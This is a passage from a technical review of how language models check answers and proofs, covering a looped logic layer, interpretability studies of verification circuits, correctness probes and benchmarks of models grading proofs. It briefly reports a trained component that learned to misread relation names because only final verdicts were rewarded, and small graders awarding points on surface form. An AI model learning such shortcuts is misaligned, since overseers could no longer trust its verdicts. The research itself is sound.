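The most favourable result comes from a network designed to chain facts. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained a small looped layer to answer questions about relations, then proved that, under certain conditions, 23 trained copies give the right answer on inputs of any size. The paper is a single-author preprint.

In the main version of the task, a text states who is whose parent, and a question asks whether one person is an ancestor of another. Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights stay fixed, reads the individual sentences. The trained layer then combines them. It keeps three yes-or-no bits for every pair of mentions of a person in the text. In each loop, a bit for the pair (i, j) can turn on if there is some third mention k for which

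A(i, k) = 1 and B(k, j) = 1.

Here A and B are tests that the layer learns. For example, if the bits already record that Ann is an ancestor of Bob and that Bob is an ancestor of Cal, the next loop can record that Ann is an ancestor of Cal. The layer can therefore follow chains up to twice as long with each loop.

The layer was trained only on yes-or-no answers about texts of up to 16 statements. In all six training runs, it answered every test question correctly on texts of up to 1,000 statements. Qwen alone performed at chance on texts of 64 or more statements.

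Mohsenvand attributes this to three design choices, each of which addresses a way that ordinary attention can fail on larger inputs:

- *Exact selection.* Softmax attention can lose the right candidate among many others, just as one bad line in a thousand would barely raise the average error in the earlier proof checker. The new layer uses exact comparisons instead.
- *Comparisons inside the layer.* A network that learns a score for each item may make errors too small to matter among 16 items but large enough to change the order among thousands. The new layer compares the items directly.
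- *A fresh state in each loop.* Small errors can accumulate when a network carries real numbers from one loop to the next. The new layer passes on only bits and rebuilds the rest from the input.

In a separate experiment, Mohsenvand trained a network to find the highest-priority item in a set. The network compared items and then took a soft count of the results. Its accuracy fell to 42 percent on sets of 4,096 items, but rose to at least 99.96 percent when Mohsenvand replaced the soft count with an exact one and kept the same weights. The network had therefore learned the right comparisons, though a test of its original answers would have suggested otherwise. An exact comparison has no useful gradient, so Mohsenvand used exact zeros and ones to compute the layer's answers but the slope of a smooth curve to compute the weight updates.

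The design also supplies part of the logic. The family-relations layer can add conclusions but never withdraw them, and it can answer yes only if a relevant bit is on. Gradient descent still had to find the tests that join two relations, and the training setup affected whether it found a general rule. On a related task, a layer trained with more loops than it needed learned to follow chains of only about 24 to 31 steps.

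The tests depend on only a few kinds of input and a few bits, so each trained layer is equivalent to a finite table. Two calculations on this table are enough to prove that the layer works at every size.

1. The first calculation shows that the layer never wrongly answers yes. If the correct answer is no, one can divide the people into the first person's descendants and everyone else, with the second person among everyone else. Every such text then corresponds to one small template. Any bit that turns on for a pair in the text also turns on for the matching pair in the template, so if the layer answers no on the template, it does so on every such text.
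2. The second shows that the layer answers yes whenever it should. It establishes that the layer can join up a chain of any length within a number of loops that grows with the logarithm of the length. Other statements in the text can only turn on more bits, so they can't undo a yes.

Together these amount to soundness and completeness for one narrow kind of inference. The proof assumes that the relations contain no cycles, that each statement and question names two different people, and that the language model has supplied the right inputs. It covers all 23 training runs that learned the task, including some about who is older than whom instead of ancestry. Lean also checked the proof for nine of the 23. The five runs that had not learned the task failed the calculations. One of these answered 3,000 random tests correctly when Mohsenvand let it run until it stopped changing, but it was too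 slow to follow chains of four or more statements in the number of loops allowed.

### What the layer cannot express

The layer works with pairs of items, and some problems need more than that. Consider these equations, in which every variable is 0 or 1 and addition is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0:

- x + y + z = 1
- x + u + v = 0
- y + u + w = 0
- z + v + w = 0

Any three of the four equations have a solution, but all four together do not. Each variable appears twice, so the left sides add up to 0, while the right sides add up to 1.

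Mohsenvand uses existing results in logic to show exactly which constraint problems this kind of layer can decide, provided it doesn't use the order of the items. They are the problems where checking small groups of variables for consistency is always enough to detect a contradiction. These include 2-SAT, where each constraint requires at least one of two conditions to hold, and two-colouring, where connected items must have different colours. The layer was trained on problems with at most 16 variables for 2-SAT and 32 for two-colouring, then tested on problems with 500. Across three runs of each, it made only one mistake, on a 2-SAT problem.

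Parity equations with three variables are not in this class, so no setting of the weights would let the layer decide whether every such system is solvable. In Mohsenvand's tests, the layer's output was identical on matched solvable and unsolvable systems. This limit applies to finding the contradiction. If a proof listed the four equations above and said to add them, a checker would only need to count how often each variable appears and add the right sides.

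### Why an ordinary transformer is different

The result shows that gradient descent can find an exact logical procedure from answers alone, but only in an architecture built for the purpose. An ordinary transformer keeps a vector for each token rather than each pair, uses softmax attention, and has a fixed number of layers with different weights. Mohsenvand's layer achieves its accuracy by doing work in each loop that grows with the cube of the number of items. The proof doesn't cover the language model alongside the layer or any procedure that model might contain.

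The benefit is also smaller on less regular text. On CLUTRR, when the layer received the family relations directly, it answered 1,039 of 1,048 test stories correctly, including every story with five to ten relations, although it had trained on stories with at most four. Mohsenvand had scored four earlier versions of the training method on the test stories before choosing this one, so the score is not a fully independent test. When the layer relied on Qwen's reading of the same stories, its best version scored 56.5 percent. Adding a small component, trained on the answers to read relations from Qwen's activations, raised this to 64.6 percent.

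That component improved the answers but identified the stated relations less accurately. It got only 76.5 to 79.1 percent of them right, compared with 88.6 percent for Qwen. It had learned to use some relation names to mean something other than their usual meanings, and the layer's rules happened to turn these into the right answers. An internal verifier that translated prose into formal language could learn to mistranslate in the same way if its training rewarded only the final verdict.

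## What happens inside language models when they check an answer?

Large language models are harder to study than small networks trained on one logical task, because researchers don't know in advance which rule a model has learned or where to look for it. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, made the problem easier by training a three-billion-parameter language model on one type of number puzzle, then tracing how it checks whether it has found the answer. Their account is probably the closest yet to a description of a verification circuit in a language model.

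### Comparing a result with a target

In the puzzle, CountDown, the model receives three or four numbers and must combine them with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can reach 28 from 20, 14 and 40 by computing 40 × 14 / 20. Lee and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B and trained it with the reinforcement learning recipe behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They rewarded the model for reaching the target and for using the right format.

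Training of this kind often makes a model's writing uniform. The trained model lists its attempts and follows each with either "(this works)" or a note such as "(not 28)", so the researchers could examine its activations just before it gave its verdict.

A linear probe on these activations separated correct attempts from incorrect ones with more than 90 percent accuracy in most layers. Adding the probe's "valid" or "invalid" direction to the activations could also reverse the model's written verdict, making it accept an incorrect attempt or reject a correct one.

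Each feed-forward layer outputs a sum of fixed vectors, weighted by how strongly the input activates them. Lee and colleagues then used the probe to pick, in every layer, the 50 vectors closest to the "valid" direction and the 50 closest to the "invalid" direction, together 0.9 percent of the total. Many correspond to recognisable words. Some of the "valid" vectors make words like "yes", "exactly" and "correctly" more likely, while several "invalid" ones make Chinese words for "failed" or "not enough" more likely.

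Switching off the "valid" vectors lowered the probability of "this" from 0.98 to 0.70 (the paper also gives 0.54), but "this" was still the most likely word, so the verdict did not change. Switching off the "invalid" vectors as well disrupted acceptance more, because this model multiplies an inactive vector by a small negative number instead of zero. The reverse of a vector for "wrong" means something like "right", so the inactive "invalid" vectors had been pushing the model slightly towards acceptance.

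The comparison with the target takes place mostly in earlier layers. Just after the model produced a right answer, 33 of its 576 attention heads gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Lee and colleagues disabled these heads on 300 problems that the model had solved and approved. The model then rejected its correct solutions almost every time and kept generating new attempts indefinitely.

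To narrow the search, the researchers calculated from the weights how strongly each head's output would activate the "valid" vectors, then disabled heads one at a time. Disabling three heads in layer 17 was enough to reduce the activations of most of the leading "valid" vectors to around zero or below.

These heads therefore seem to detect a match and signal it to the vectors that produce "this works". Without that signal, the model rejects the attempt, which is a reasonable default in a puzzle where most attempts fail. In proof-checking terms, disabling the heads destroys completeness. The test included only problems with a correct solution, so it doesn't show whether the same heads also keep the model from accepting wrong ones.

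Disabling other sets of attention heads also stopped the model from checking, which fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that several circuits can support one behaviour. Lee and colleagues claim only to have found a critical component of the circuit.

Similar components exist in models without the special training. Lee and colleagues gave the original Qwen2.5-3B five worked examples of CountDown in its prompt. As before, disabling the heads that attended to the target interfered with checking almost every time, but disabling the chosen three heads was less effective. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

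In a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a comparable effect required disabling 351 of the 1,920 attention heads. Even then, the model usually called a correct solution wrong, wrote "Wait", and corrected itself. Either the larger model has other ways of making the comparison, or the intervention missed part of the mechanism.

This check is much simpler than judging an inference. By the time the model gives its verdict, it has already written "560 / 20 = 28", and the prompt contains the target 28. The identified heads help it compare the two numbers. They don't establish that 560 divided by 20 is 28, and if the model had miscalculated 40 + 14 − 20 as 28, the numbers would still have matched. For the five-line proof of A → A, the equivalent would be confirming that the last line matches the claim without checking whether any line follows. Lee and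 colleagues acknowledge that many tasks require a model to check against general knowledge instead of a number in the prompt. They speculate that such checks end in similar activations, but they didn't test this.

### Adding correctly but missing a wrong sum

Arithmetic is a simple case where matching numbers is not enough to check an answer. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on word problems that require adding two one-digit numbers. Each problem came with a short solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model had to classify the solution as valid or invalid.

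The researchers first put a wrong number in one place, either the sum or the final answer. They counted a model as right only if it rejected the altered solution and accepted the original. Qwen-2.5-1.5B did this for about 60 percent of pairs, and a version of the same model specialised for mathematics did so for 99 percent. The other two models scored between 86 and 90 percent.

When the same wrong number appeared in both places ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."), Qwen-2.5-1.5B got only 12 percent of these pairs right, usually because it called the wrong solution valid. The other three models also had serious difficulty. Yet all four gave the correct result every time when asked to complete the sum.

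Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads that respond strongly when the digits of the sum and the final answer agree, whether or not the sum is right. They call these *consistency heads*. To test their role, the researchers ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with the repeated error and replaced the activations of six consistency heads with activations from a solution where only the sum was wrong. The model then became much better at spotting the error. The same intervention worked in the other three models.

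The models evidently compute the right sum but don't use it in the check. A linear probe could read the correct sum only from the upper layers, whereas the consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers. Information moves only upwards through the layers within a forward pass, so a result that appears in layer 22 cannot reach a head in layer 12.

Bertolazzi and colleagues supplied the missing connection by adding the layer 22 activation at the first digit of the written sum to the layer 1 activation at the second digit. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with no marked loss on solutions where only the sum was wrong. The model already had the parts needed for a correct check, but it computed the sum too late for the check to use it.

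Written checking might provide the same connection. If the model first writes "5 + 8 is 13", later forward passes receive the correct sum in the lowest layer. This would help explain why a model can miss an error when it answers immediately but find it when it writes out its work first. This explanation is an inference from how transformers work, and the experiment did not test it.

In these models, the circuit that produced the right sum was largely separate from the one that checked whether a given sum was correct. This also weakens the argument that a model able to write valid proof steps must have a procedure that can judge them. Similarly, a model might reliably cancel only non-zero factors in its own proofs but have no mechanism for comparing someone else's cancellation with the one it would have made.

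Current frontier models may not have the same gap, since they are far larger and have had much more training on mathematics. A larger model may finish simple sums in earlier layers, or repeat the comparison in later ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues searched for circuits with a linear approximation, which estimates the effect of changing each connection without changing them one by one. The circuits they found contain less than 0.1 percent of the connections and reproduce nearly all of the behaviour, but the method can miss parts of a circuit.

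### What do probes of correctness detect?

Reasoning models often produce several answers before settling on one, and their activations contain information about which answers are right. That information could reflect at least three things. The first is logical validity, meaning that each step follows. The second is the correctness of the answer, which doesn't require a valid proof; the proof that divides by *a* reaches a true conclusion through an invalid step. The third is confidence, meaning how strongly the model favours its answer over the alternatives, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

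Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each chain of thought into parts at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the answer in each part as right or wrong. They then trained a small probe to predict this label from the reasoning model's last-layer activation at the end of the part.

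A probe's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. Most probes had an AUC above 0.7 on new problems of the kind they were trained on. A probe of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model exceeded 0.9 on AIME, an American contest with whole-number answers, although that test had only 104 answers from 25 problems.

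The scores were also fairly well calibrated. When a calibrated probe gives many answers an 80 percent chance of being correct, about 80 percent of them are correct. The average gap between predicted and actual frequency was 0.01 to 0.14, depending on the model and dataset.

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) developed *LiLaVe*, a method that uses decision trees instead of a neural probe to read correctness from a model's activations. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, using labels that recorded only whether the final answer was right. The method scored an AUC of 0.86 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 0.88 on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The probabilities Llama gave its own last tokens scored 0.78 and 0.67, and asking Llama to rate its confidence from 1 to 10 scored 0.68 and 0.79. The activations therefore hold information about correctness that these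 simple confidence measures miss.

If the probes detected a general check, they should also work on kinds of problems they weren't trained on. The table shows how well they transferred. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles, and each equation has one unknown.

| Study and model | Training data | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 0.82 | MATH 0.80, AIME 0.69, KnowLogic 0.56 |
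| Zhang and colleagues, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH | 0.84 | GSM8K 0.83, AIME 0.76, KnowLogic 0.63 |
| Zhang and colleagues, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | KnowLogic | 0.67 | GSM8K 0.77, MATH 0.74, AIME 0.81 |
| Piotrowski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.86 | Equations 0.87, MATH 0.84 |
| Piotrowski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.88 | GSM8K 0.72, equations 0.53 |
| Piotrowski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Equations | 0.93 | GSM8K 0.75, MATH 0.71 |

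Piotrowski and colleagues call their probes' transfer between datasets excellent, but a probe trained on competition problems was close to guessing on simple equations. Of the tasks tested, the logic puzzles come closest to judging an inference, and the probes did worst on them. Even the probe trained on logic puzzles did better on mathematics than on new puzzles. That suggests the activations carry a weaker signal about the puzzles, though the multiple-choice format may also contribute, since a model can pick the right option by bad reasoning. Calibration transferred less well than AUC, and on AIME the average calibration gap was between 0.25 and 0.31 for probes trained on other datasets.

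Both studies found some of the signal before there was an answer to check. Piotrowski and colleagues could predict success better than chance from the first few tokens of a solution, especially on MATH. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict whether the next answer in a chain of thought would be right. Their probe was about 65 percent accurate a tenth of the way towards that answer and 79 percent accurate at its best. About 77 percent of that model's answers on MATH were right, so these accuracies are less impressive than the AUC scores. So part of the signal must come from something other than checking the finished answer, such as how hard the question is or how well the earlier work went.

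Piotrowski and colleagues had Llama read solutions by another model, Phi-3.5-mini. A probe on Llama's activations scored between 0.76 and 0.94 across five datasets, almost the same as a probe on Phi's own activations, which scored between 0.78 and 0.96. Most of the useful information is therefore available to a model that only reads the solution, so a model's confidence in its own choice is not the whole explanation either. Llama may be checking the solution, but the probe could also be detecting clues in the text or the difficulty of the question.

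*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether individual steps are right, so its labels are closer to logical validity. Its probes have fewer than 10 million parameters and were trained on activations from Qwen3-8B and other models. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the steps with access to the reference answer, and in a second version the model under study labelled its own steps.

Wrong steps are rare, so Ni and colleagues measured how precisely the probes identified them. The score is roughly the share of flagged steps that are wrong, averaged over different levels of strictness. Random flagging scores the same as the error rate. For Qwen3-8B, probes on the model's activations scored 0.53 to 0.56 on MATH, against 0.17 for random flagging. On ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics, they scored only 0.26 to 0.28, against 0.15, while a separate language model trained to grade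 steps scored 0.33.

The probe for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.68 on ProofNet. Part of the improvement must come from changes in the test, because a separate grader without access to the activations also improved, from 0.31 to 0.65. The larger model wrote in a different format, each sentence counted as a step, and another language model supplied the labels.

Those labels limit what the scores can mean. DeepSeek-R1's labels agreed with human judgements on about 90 percent of a sample that included proof steps. Only about 15 percent of Qwen3-8B's proof steps were wrong, so mislabelling one step in ten would add a lot of noise. A labeller that knows the final answer may also mark a step as wrong because it leads to a wrong result, even if the step follows from the line before.

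Ni and colleagues interpret the signal as the model's confidence in its reasoning. Combining a probe with a separate grader worked better than either alone on all three mathematical datasets, as one would expect if the grader contributed knowledge and the probe contributed information about the model's confidence. But confidence and validity usually rise and fall together, and this result doesn't show which one the probe detects.

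In the correctness studies, the signal that predicts right answers is probably a mixture of confidence, difficulty and possibly some checking. *ReProbe* comes closer to measuring validity, but its weak result on proofs for the 8-billion-parameter model gives little reason to think the probe had found a general verifier. A clearer test would give the probe matched pairs of proofs, one valid and one invalid, that both reach true conclusions.

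### Circuits for logical inference

Checking a proof step also requires the model to recognise a valid inference, but a model can reach a correct conclusion through a mechanism that has nothing to do with logic. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate models trained only to predict text, argues this using known circuits. For example, GPT-2 has a circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit finds the names, suppresses the one that appears twice, and outputs the other.

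Applied to logic, the same rule would complete "If A then B. A. Therefore" with B, which is valid, but it would also complete "If A then B. B. Therefore" with A, which is a fallacy. Someone who tested only the first pattern would wrongly conclude that the model had learned modus ponens.

More recent work looks for circuits that carry out deductions. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly uses artificial examples with an explicit logical structure. It concentrates on attention, so it may miss what feed-forward layers contribute, and its circuits may not carry over to other models or to ordinary prose. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the logic of "and", "or" and "if … then". Even if researchers found a complete circuit for drawing inferences, they still wouldn't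 know whether the model uses it to judge inferences, since Bertolazzi and colleagues found a separation between computing and checking in arithmetic.

Formal proofs would be a good setting for studying how models check answers, because the kernel provides an exact label for every example. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes a system of learned evaluators that predicts Lean's verdicts with 87.8 percent accuracy. That figure doesn't show how the system makes its predictions, but researchers could study such a network with the same interventions they used on the CountDown model.

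### Which findings are causal?

The strongest causal evidence is about how models compare numbers. When Lee and colleagues disabled attention heads in the CountDown model, it stopped accepting correct solutions. Bertolazzi and colleagues changed models' verdicts by changing the activations of consistency heads. Their claim that the correct sum appears too late rests partly on a probe, which shows only a correlation, but their experiment moving the activation from layer 22 to layer 1 gives it causal support.

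The evidence from the three studies of correctness probes is correlational. Zhang and colleagues used software to stop a model's reasoning once their probe gave an answer a high enough score, which cut token use by 24 percent and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 88.2 percent instead of 88.6. Without this software, the model kept reasoning after answers that the probe had rated as almost certainly right, so the information was readable but had little effect on when the model stopped. Showing that this information affects the model's verdicts would take an intervention like the one Lee and colleagues made along their probe's direction in CountDown.

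## How well do current models judge proofs?

Researchers have traced how a language model checks an answer only in simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers. They measure how well models check whole proofs by comparing the models' verdicts with experts' verdicts. The models can usually write at length before giving a verdict, so these tests measure internal and written checking together.

### Verdicts on 888 proofs

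*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 888 proofs that language models wrote for problems from university courses, textbooks, doctoral exams and a student contest. Experts with PhD-level training looked for the first fatal error in each proof (one that breaks the whole argument) and noted any smaller errors before it.

One of the proofs is meant to show that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the smallest perimeter. It derives that a curve with the smallest perimeter must have constant curvature and must therefore be a circle. The experts marked the conclusion as a fatal error because the proof never shows that a curve with the smallest perimeter exists. They also noted a fixable error in an earlier step, which mixes two sign conventions.

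Ten models judged the proofs, all at their highest reasoning effort. The table gives percentages for seven of them, averaged over four attempts. The last column is the share of valid proofs accepted minus the share of invalid proofs accepted. It would be zero for a model that ignored the proofs' content.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
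| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 32 |

Current models can all tell valid proofs from invalid ones to some extent, but none comes close to rejecting every invalid proof. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than three in five invalid proofs. GPT-5.2 rejected far more of them but also rejected a third of the valid ones, so it was no better at telling the two apart.

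Kong and colleagues also scored the reasons behind each verdict. A separate model compared these reasons with the experts' notes. It gave a correct rejection full credit if the reasons identified every important error, 0.75 if they identified the main error but were otherwise incomplete, and 0.5 if they matched the notes poorly. Wrongly accepting a proof scored zero. GPT-5.5-xhigh scored 55.1 out of 100 on invalid proofs.

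That score is an average of partial credits, so the model didn't necessarily give the right reason for 55.1 percent of the proofs. Dividing the score by the rejection rate gives an average credit of about 0.75 per correct rejection. GPT-5.5-xhigh could have reached that average by finding the main error every time, or by giving poor reasons for almost half of its correct rejections and perfect ones for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.8, the average is about 0.92, so at most about 15 percent of its correct rejections had poor reasons. Claude rejected few invalid proofs, but its reasons usually matched the experts'.

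### Why good writers can be poor judges

Kong and colleagues compared how well models write proofs with how well they judge them, using 31 doctoral-level problems and 91 proofs to judge. Spearman's rank correlation between models' writing scores and their overall judging scores, which took reasons into account, was only 0.21. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

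Models that wrote better proofs were better at rejecting invalid ones (correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49), a difference the overall score doesn't show. GPT-5.5-xhigh wrote the best proofs but accepted only 53 percent of the valid proofs in this set and ranked eighth of the 11 entries as a judge. GLM-5.2 ranked seventh as a writer and first as a judge. The correlations are rough because there were only 11 entries, two of them the same model at different settings. Another limitation is that an automatic judge assigned the writing scores.

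Part of the mismatch comes from how strict each model is. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs in the full set, and in 94 of those cases it treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as an error.

Judging a proof also differs from writing one because a writer can choose an approach it knows how to finish, while a judge has to follow someone else's. Of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failed proofs, 41 went wrong in the choice of strategy, often because the model tried to refute a true statement. Only two had structural errors such as a missing case. As a judge, it accepted 25 proofs with structural errors. We don't know how many such proofs it judged, so we can't calculate a detection rate, but a model that rarely makes an error in its own proofs can evidently still miss it in others. Bertolazzi and colleagues found something similar in small models that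 could add correctly but didn't notice wrong sums.

### The effect of choosing confusing proofs

These rates don't apply to ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues filtered the benchmark for difficulty. They had a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge each candidate proof several times, then kept proofs on which its verdicts differed and dropped those that were easy for it.

This filter probably makes all the models look worse. If one invalid proof in five is confusing, a judge that rejects 73 percent of the confusing ones and 99 percent of the others rejects about 94 percent overall. But the filter may also have removed invalid proofs that the smaller model accepted every time, since its verdicts on those would have agreed too, and those proofs could contain the errors that are hardest to detect.

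*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of theorems from theoretical computer science, gives a more favourable picture. It accepts a proof if at least two of three separate GPT-5.5 verdicts are positive. An author reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. However, if a quarter of accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of ten would still contain no wrong ones about 6 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 had also criticised and revised its drafts of all ten proofs before judging them.

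### A judge trained on expert notes

Kong and colleagues also trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B to judge proofs, using about 2,000 expert annotations. The table shows how it did on 94 held-out proofs as they added each part of the method.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards only the verdict | 65.5 | 67.3 |
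| Reinforcement learning that also rewards the reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| With more annotated proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 |
| With repaired proofs as well | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| With eight passes that must all accept | 79.4 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 |

Up to the fourth row, training made the judge much stricter but only somewhat better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. The largest improvement came from about 1,200 repaired proofs, which models made by correcting flawed ones as the experts suggested. These raised the acceptance rate for valid proofs by 25 points and lowered the rejection rate for invalid ones by only 3.

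A repaired proof should look much like its flawed original, and the earlier analysis of gradient descent suggested that training on such pairs should favour learning to check proofs over learning a shortcut. The repaired proofs also corrected an imbalance in the training data, which had contained more proofs labelled invalid than valid. But rebalancing the labels alone would normally make a model reject fewer valid proofs and accept more invalid ones.

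The test set had only 94 proofs, so two or three judgments could account for a difference of a few points. The held-out proofs were new to the judge, though it may have seen other proofs of the same problems. It also received a reference solution, which may have let it compare each proof with that solution instead of checking every step.

### Planted errors in olympiad solutions

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted known errors in correct solutions. They took the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each worth seven points, and matched parts of the official solutions to items in the marking scheme. To make each new version, they drew a target mark at random and damaged the parts that would reduce the solution to that mark.

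Trojan-Bench is a set of 48 solutions marked by two human experts. The most common planted errors were logical gaps, followed by theorems used where their conditions fail. The first problem asks for a proof that every digit of nᵏ in base 2n exceeds a given number when n is odd and large enough. An error in setting up the base-2n representation is more serious than a slip late in the proof because later steps depend on it.

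The main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49.

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of solutions to which one grader gave i points and the other j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each grader gave each mark as often as they actually did, but the two graders' marks were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the weights are squares, one disagreement of seven points counts as much as 49 disagreements of one point.

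The two experts reached a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58 percent of solutions and came within one point of each other on 85 percent.

Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models, counting versions of the same model with and without extended reasoning separately. When the models had the reference solution and marking scheme, the best kappa was 0.69, obtained by averaging 16 attempts. The best kappa fell to 0.53 among the 14 models they also ran without either aid. The table gives average results for single attempts. A positive error means the model gave too many points.

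| Model | Kappa with reference | Kappa without | Average error with reference (points) | Average error without (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, extended reasoning | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no extended reasoning | 0.23 | 0.07 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
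| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 | +3.1 | +0.8 |

The results without a reference solution are more relevant to an internal verifier. Each flawed solution was made by altering the reference, so a model given both can look for differences without working out whether a step follows.

The reference and marking scheme made some models worse at grading. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models tended to award most of the points for each item in the scheme, apparently because they focused on surface form when given it. A solution with a few planted errors is well suited to exposing this shortcut. Without the scheme, several models became too harsh, so leniency depends on the instructions as well as the model.

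Extended reasoning made a similarly large difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2's kappa with the reference was 0.61 with extended reasoning and 0.29 without it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two modes differed by only 0.07. A model without extended reasoning can still write a justification before its mark, so this comparison doesn't completely remove written checking.

Some models also improved with a more elaborate written procedure, in which they argue for each mark from 0 to 7 and then rate the arguments over 16 rounds. Compared with a majority vote over 16 attempts, this raised kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

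### Checking research proofs one step at a time

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested whether a model finds more errors if it has to write out every step. The test used 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a challenge made up of questions from mathematicians' own research. Experts had found 11 valid and 10 invalid. A judge had to reject each invalid proof and identify a faulty step in it.

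The simplest judges received the whole proof in one prompt. Another read it sentence by sentence. The most elaborate was an agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly and keeps notes. It works as follows:

1. The agent splits the proof into small deductions and marks each as open.
2. It expands each deduction into a more detailed argument, listing which statements come from the proof, which come from outside and which are routine.
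3. It marks a step as verified only if every outside result has a proof or a precise source and applies in that setting.
4. It marks a step as flawed only if it can state a specific error, and then re-examines that error before rejecting the proof.
5. If five further rounds bring no progress, it rejects the proof.

The table gives averages over three trials.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 |
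|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one prompt | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, one prompt | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4, step-by-step agent | 8 | 10 |

All the simpler methods accepted one proof that presented false outside claims in a rigorous format. The agent rejected this proof because the method required it to find support for each outside claim. But the agent also rejected three valid proofs, so it judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same total as the sentence-by-sentence judge.

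Two of those rejections involved proofs that inverted the diagonal entries of positive semi-definite matrices. The agent objected that these entries can be zero, and zero can't be inverted. Experts had accepted the step because such matrices normally have strictly positive diagonals in that field. These proofs resemble the earlier one that divided by *a*, except that the missing condition here was a convention the model didn't apply.

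The result fits the idea that much of the useful checking happens in writing, but the agent could also search the web, used more computation, and rejected any proof it couldn't finish checking. That last rule would make a judge reject more invalid proofs even if it understood them no better. The improvement on invalid proofs was about two of ten.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 verdicts right from a single prompt asking it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects its training data may have included discussions of these public problems. The wording of the prompt may also have helped.

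### What about newer models?

No paper yet appears to report how often GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 accept proofs that experts labeled valid and reject those labeled invalid. The rates above may therefore understate what the newest models can do.

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* with no errors found. This tested their ability to write proofs rather than judge them, and proofs of these theorems have been public for centuries. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to judge whether 225 Lean templates faithfully represented problems stated in ordinary language, which doesn't involve deciding whether a proof is valid.

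### Shortcuts, incomplete checks and different standards

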